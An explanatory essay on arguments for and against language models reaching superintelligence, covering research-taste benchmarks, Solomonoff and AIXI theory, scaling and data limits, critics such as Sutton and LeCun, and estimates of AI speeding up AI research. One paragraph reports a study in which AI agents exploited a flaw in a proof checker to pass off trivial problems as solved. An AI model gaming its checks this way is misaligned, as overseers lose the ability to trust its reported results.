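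Progress on benchmarks has been faster where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models had been improving two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. A fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A program can score that test too, so checkable answers alone are not enough for faster progress. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on such conditions, but says there was too little early data to be sure.

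Two tests from 2026 measured research judgement, which is harder to check than mathematics or code. In August, Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research (*TASTE*, 2026). The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for humans. Random guessing would score at least 60 per cent about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little skill at the task. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one below it. A test of 92 pairs is too small to prove that models have become worse, but the results show no sign of the rapid improvement seen in mathematics.

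*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides contrary evidence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. It designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same throughout, ran them. Jaffe and Sherburn found that it used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

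The main difference between TasteVal and TASTE is that TasteVal gives the model feedback. A model that chooses a poor experiment sees a poor result and can choose a better one next time. Better choices also reduce the computing power it needs, which developers can measure and train a model to reduce. In TASTE, the model judges each pair once, without trying anything out, and the value of a safety proposal may become clear only after years of work.

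The tests also define success differently. TASTE measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points wherever it disagreed with them. That could explain some of the low scores. To confirm it, researchers would have to carry out both proposals in each pair and measure which did more to make AI safe, but they have no agreed way to measure that.

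## The argument from pattern learning to superintelligence, and its critics

People who expect language models to lead to superintelligence rarely set out the whole argument in one place. It has to get from good predictions of text to superintelligence, which includes skill at work that no program can mark. Put together from what its defenders say, it has four premises:

1. A model that predicts varied data well enough must have learned how the things that produced the data work.
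2. The same training procedure keeps improving, in field after field, as it gets more data and computing power.
3. The result can exceed the people who wrote the data.
4. Such systems will speed up AI research, and with it their own improvement.

Premises 1 to 3 are about what this way of learning can achieve, and premise 4 is about how fast. Someone who rejects only premise 4 should still expect superintelligence, but later.

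### Does predicting text require understanding it?

Ilya Sutskever gave the best-known statement of premise 1 in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever said that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's thoughts and circumstances shape what they write, so a model that captures them can better predict the next word. Pachocki believes that progress in training compressors is the key to understanding AI's overall advance. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team also treated pretraining as compression, which would explain why a small drop in loss can greatly change a model's behaviour.

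The network trained on planetary orbits is a counterexample to the general claim that good prediction requires understanding, since it predicted positions almost perfectly without learning the law of gravity. Defenders can reply that text is far more varied than orbits, so learning the underlying rules improves prediction more for text. This reply is plausible, but it reduces the premise to the weaker claim that good prediction requires understanding only once the data are varied enough and the loss is low enough, and nobody can say beforehand how varied or how low that is.

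### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The theory behind premise 1 is much older than language models. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets the weight

2^(−length in bits),

so a program that is one bit longer counts half as much. The predictor discards every program whose output contradicts the data and averages the predictions of the rest, using these weights.

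Suppose the data are 0101010101, and only two programs fit (the lengths are invented):

| Program | Length | Weight | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "01" forever | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| Write "01" five times, then only 1s | 16 bits | 1/65,536 | 1 |

The shorter program has 64 times the weight of the longer one, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 64/65, or about 98 per cent. If the next digit is 1, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one gets all the weight. The method therefore gives more weight to simple explanations but discards them when the data contradict them.

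The predictor's total loss is also limited. If a 1,000-bit program produced the data, that program predicts every digit correctly and is never ruled out, so the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least the program's weight, 2^(−1000). Since loss in bits is −log₂ of the probability, the total loss is at most 1,000 bits, however long the sequence. Over a million digits, that is an average of at most 0.001 bits per digit. A similar limit holds for data that involve chance, where it applies to the loss beyond what chance makes unavoidable.

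An ideal predictor soon does almost as well as one given the rule behind the data from the start. If one short rule lies behind thousands of different observations, the predictor will find it.

### AIXI and a formula for intelligence

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't choose actions, so the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined it with reinforcement learning in an ideal agent called AIXI. At each step, AIXI uses the weighted programs to calculate the expected reward of every possible plan. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and updates the weights.

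AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. Pulling an unfamiliar lever may be worthwhile with 1,000 rounds left in a game, because a lever that turns out to be better can be used in many later rounds. With one round left, it is worthwhile only if the unfamiliar lever already looks like the best choice.

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned this ideal into a measure of intelligence in 2007:

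Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment with its own rules and rewards, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Three invented ones are enough to show how it works:

| Environment | K | Weight | Go specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
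|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the lit button | 3 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Continue a pattern | 5 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Play Go | 10 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Total score | | | 0.017 | 0.138 |

The specialist is perfect at Go but scores far lower overall. The formula therefore accounts for the breadth that Good and Bostrom required of a superintelligence and that AlphaGo lacks. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

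The weights are also a weakness. The simplest environments count for so much that becoming perfect at Go would raise the generalist's total by only 0.0004. K also depends on the programming language, so Go would count for more in a language with a single short command for its rules. Theorists often treat the choice of language as irrelevant, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from any such language into another. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), whose team at Google DeepMind includes both Hutter and Legg, concede in *From AGI to ASI* that the choice may matter in practice.

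### Why an unlimited learner proves little about a real one

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor or AIXI. About 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs are 100 bits long, roughly the length of a twelve-letter word. A computer that tested a billion billion programs a second would need 40,000 years to test them all, and each extra bit doubles the time. Some programs also run forever, and no general method can identify them all in advance.

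Real training uses gradient descent, which doesn't consider every program, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. Given enough data on many kinds of motion, Solomonoff's predictor would have favoured a program containing Newton's law, but nobody can prove that gradient descent would do the same. The orbit network's failure doesn't refute Solomonoff's theory, because the network never carried out his procedure.

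Genewein and colleagues try to narrow the gap. They cite research from 2023 showing that most of AIXI's computation could in principle go into its predictor, and research from 2024 suggesting that training a large network on the logarithmic loss could in principle approach the universal limit. On this view, pretraining on the internet approximates universal compression, the approximation improves with scale, and planning can be added on top. Both steps assume a sufficiently expressive network and a sufficiently powerful training method. They call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't provide a design for an engine.

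The theory answers one objection, that prediction is the wrong sort of task to produce general intelligence. It does not establish whether today's networks come anywhere near the ideal with the computing power people can afford.

### Does one method keep improving as it grows?

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute" increases about tenfold every year. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. They warn that each factor is uncertain.

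In November 2025 Sutskever, who had done as much as anyone to popularise scaling, told Patel that scale alone would no longer be enough. Sutskever, who by then ran a new company called Safe Superintelligence, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that was giving way to a new age of research. Sutskever thinks the main problem is that models generalise far worse than people do, and that they resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did very well after only 100 hours of practice.

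The loss records OpenAI published a year later complicate this view without refuting it. Raschka reads them as evidence that pretraining has not reached a plateau, and Cotra and Denain found that the fall in loss had sped up in 2026. But the loss can fall because of better methods as well as larger models, and Sutskever had called for new research.

François Chollet, a computer scientist, had built a test around the same concern. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. By this definition, a program that masters Go after 29 million games may have great skill but little intelligence. Each puzzle in Chollet's test, ARC-AGI, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change such as filling every closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to work out the rule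 and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers is little help.

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 scored zero. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 that had trained on the test's public puzzles scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. A harder version of the test followed in March 2025, and at first the best models solved only a few per cent of its puzzles. By December that year, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed 50 per cent.

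These results count against the claim that language models can't learn a new rule from a few examples. They are weaker evidence that models learn efficiently, since models may practise on thousands of similar puzzles and write long reasoning for each one. A third version of the test replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

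### Running out of text

The supply of human writing grows much more slowly than the demand for it as training data. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expected models to train on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

By the Chinchilla scaling formula, 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss came from having too little training text, and with 300 trillion tokens that would fall to 0.04. Training on all the remaining text in the world would therefore lower the loss by only about 0.13, although even a small drop can bring new abilities.

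Models can generate more training text, but training on it carelessly makes them worse. Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of ordinary text. A 1,000-word sample written by a model has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. If the word is missing, the next model, trained only on that sample, would never produce it, and neither would later models trained the same way. Repeating the process gradually removes other rare features of the text too.

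If a program checks a model's answers and keeps only the correct ones, however, the new data contain information that the model lacked, namely which of its answers were right. AlphaGo Zero's self-play worked on a similar principle. Genewein and colleagues think that generated data, simulations and interaction could mean that the data shortage slows progress instead of stopping it. This is most plausible for mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

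### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

The proof of VP ≠ VNP and AlphaGo Zero's games already show that a learning system can surpass what people had achieved before it. Researchers disagree about whether a system can do this in every field and what kind of training it would need.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Supporters of large language models often cite it, but Sutton regards those models as an example of the mistake of building on human knowledge, because they depend on what people have written. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton objected that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world, so it has no goal and no feedback when it is wrong.

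Sutton and David Silver proposed an alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Their agents would learn continuously over months or years, with rewards based on measurable results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep instead of from a person's opinion of its advice. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. In 2026 Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company aiming to build systems that learn this way.

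The contrast with language models has become less sharp because they are now also trained on problems whose answers can be checked, which is a form of learning from experience. Genewein and colleagues write that these later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining in the computing power they use. Sutton's objection applies to relying on pretraining alone, which no leading company now does. It also still applies where results take years to appear or nobody can measure them.

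Genewein and colleagues describe a danger in automatic rewards. In a 2026 study, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread, and many agents used it to "solve" problems that remained unsolved. Other agents noticed, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not stop the cheating. When humans can no longer judge a system's work, its evaluation depends entirely on the checker, so results that exploit a fault in the checker can be mistaken for progress.

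### LeCun: models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, has argued for years that text is too poor a source for AI to learn from. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in 16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 bytes, or about 10¹⁴. The largest language models train on a similar amount of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read, but they have not learned from it how to clear a table, as the child has from experience.

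The comparison is less decisive than it looks. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as a moment before, so the number of bytes overstates how much a child can learn from them. People blind from birth still grow up with normal intelligence. However, children act on the world and see what happens, and text doesn't provide that.

LeCun also argues that if each token has even a small chance of taking an answer permanently off course, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can't recover from its errors. R1-Zero learned to check its earlier steps, and a proof checker can reject a faulty step before the model builds on it.

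LeCun's alternative is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts video pixel by pixel uses most of its capacity on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of individual leaves. A JEPA first turns each scene into a shorter list of numbers and then predicts the list for the next scene, so it can omit those details. The training procedure has to prevent the network from turning every scene into the same list, which would make its predictions perfect but useless.

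Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), which LeCun helped develop, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan a robot arm's movements to pick up and place objects in laboratories it had not trained in. This is an advantage over learning from text alone, though it covers only a few skills. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to develop such models.

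A related doubt is whether models can form concepts that their training data lacks. Genewein and colleagues call this limit the "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, proposed. They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with the text limited to what people knew before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, today's models get concepts from their training data that they couldn't have formed themselves.

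Nobody has tested this on the scale described, and a person locked in a library in 1650 would probably have failed too. Physicists needed telescopes, pendulums and more than two centuries of measurement. The thought experiment therefore supports Sutton, Silver and LeCun on the need for contact with the world, but it doesn't show that a machine with laboratories and instruments would fail. Such a machine would still have to wait for the results of its experiments. A model can propose a thousand drugs in an hour, but a trial may have to follow patients for two years.

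### How much AI speeds up AI research

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

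Its figures from November cover tasks that researchers handed to agents, and count those the agents finished without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the changes over time:

| Time the task would take a person | Finished in March | Finished in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks also changed. If agents always finished 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 26 to 72 per cent would raise the overall completion rate from 23 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely, but the figures can't distinguish better agents from better choices about what to delegate. Success also varied widely by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed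 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex tasks in writing the code that runs finished models.

The Rundown AI adds that researchers at OpenAI still criticised the agents' judgement. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the coding agent Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Finished tasks are only an indirect measure of progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure whether models are actually improving faster. A small team worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates, which compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace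 from March 2024 until then:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, one year brought almost two years' worth of progress. The lower figure of 1.4 might mean that the benchmarks had understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

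Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI. If that estimate is right, Anthropic's pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times its earlier pace (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

Outsiders can't check that judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. There was also no control group. The benchmarks consist mainly of well-specified tasks, so the estimate may not hold for open-ended work. Still, the result surprised well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points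 out that the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI speeding up progress. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

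### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the removed evidence.

Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from larger training runs. Suppose each used to contribute half. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (from 0.5 + 0.5 to 1.5 + 0.5). Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work, so tripling that rate takes nine times the work.

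Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates a factor of four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. This agreement supports the estimate only mildly, because people often misjudge their own productivity and the factor of ten depends on the assumption of equal shares.

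Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on the strength of the feedback loop. Suppose an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large, which produces another, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r).

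If r is 0.2, an initial improvement of 10 points levels off at a total of 12.5 points, but if r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as current data suggest just to sustain itself. In the simple formula above, the current data correspond to an r of 0.1 to 0.2. He argues that each further gain takes exponentially more resources because ideas become harder to find. He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself and expects progress to be extremely fast by the standards of almost any other technology.

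Naam claimed in an article published on 27 September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss figures, both from November, make that claim hard to maintain. But they don't refute the calculation about the loop, because a new tool can double the pace of work once without doubling it again. A speed-up that keeps growing from one generation of models to the next would be better evidence, and a single estimate can't show that.

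Genewein and colleagues reply to the claim about ideas. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people takes decades. If AI systems could do the research, effective compute that grows tenfold a year would be enough to run 18 times as many of them in about 15 months. But these AI researchers would still need chips for their experiments, and someone would have to check their results. For example, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI.

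### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for superintelligence than Bostrom did. By artificial general intelligence, or AGI, they mean a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do it perhaps ten times as fast. They describe four routes from one to the other, which could run in parallel:

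- **Scaling:** more computing power, data and larger models continue to bring improvements.
- **New methods:** researchers replace or substantially change today's approach.
- **Collectives:** many AGI systems work together as a company or research institute does.
- **Self-improvement:** AI speeds up AI research in a repeating loop.

AI systems could be superintelligent collectively even if none of them were a genius alone. If progress stopped at human level, companies could still run millions of copies of a model that share what they learn almost instantly. Human groups benefit from members who know different things, so it is unknown how well copies of one model would work together.

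Genewein and colleagues don't claim that pretraining alone will be enough. They report a fairly broad consensus that today's methods fall short even of AGI, with continual learning and robust planning among the missing parts. They expect researchers may be able to add these without starting again, but accept that progress could also reach a limit by the end of the decade.

### Disagreements about ability, speed and society

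In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a "superintelligence perspective" which holds that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to systems far beyond the most capable humans, and that those systems will transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams favours what he calls responsible scepticism, which doubts the predicted speed and scale of these changes without dismissing today's models as fancy autocomplete or predicting that deep learning is about to stall. He admits that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the best of them give no reason to doubt the predicted direction.

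Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

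| Position | What AI will be able to do | How fast | Effects on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence perspective | Far exceed the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | Within years, through AI-run research | Radical change soon afterwards |
| Genewein and colleagues | Possibly exceed large groups of experts | Very uncertain; could speed up or stall | Possibly a series of transformations |
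| Williams | Exceed humans more unevenly | More slowly | More gradual change |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Keep improving quickly, with superintelligence not assumed | Faster on checkable tasks than on open-ended ones | Transformative, at a pace set by people and institutions |

People often use evidence from one column to argue about another. The proofs of 2026 are evidence about ability, but they don't show how soon AI will be as good at choosing research projects, or whether hospitals will change how they work. METR's assessment is evidence about speed, mostly on well-specified tasks. Slow change in offices and factories wouldn't show that models lack ability, since electricity took decades to change how people lived.

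AI could also change society a great deal without superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues assume that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, even if no model became more capable.

### What researchers expect

In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before.

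Other participants were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many answers reflected the question's wording more than a worked-out view.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a more recent survey, which covered premise 2 directly, in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics, and 76 per cent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. This is strong disagreement with the simplest version of the argument, but respondents could still have expected AGI soon through new approaches. "Current approaches" in early 2025 also included less training on checkable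 problems than companies use now.

Both surveys predate the mathematical results of 2026 and the evidence of faster AI research, so they are a poor guide to what researchers believe today. Forecasts of AI progress have also been too cautious before. Williams recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. However, Olympiad problems have answers that people can mark, and underestimating progress there doesn't establish that forecasters are making the same mistake about work without clear answers.
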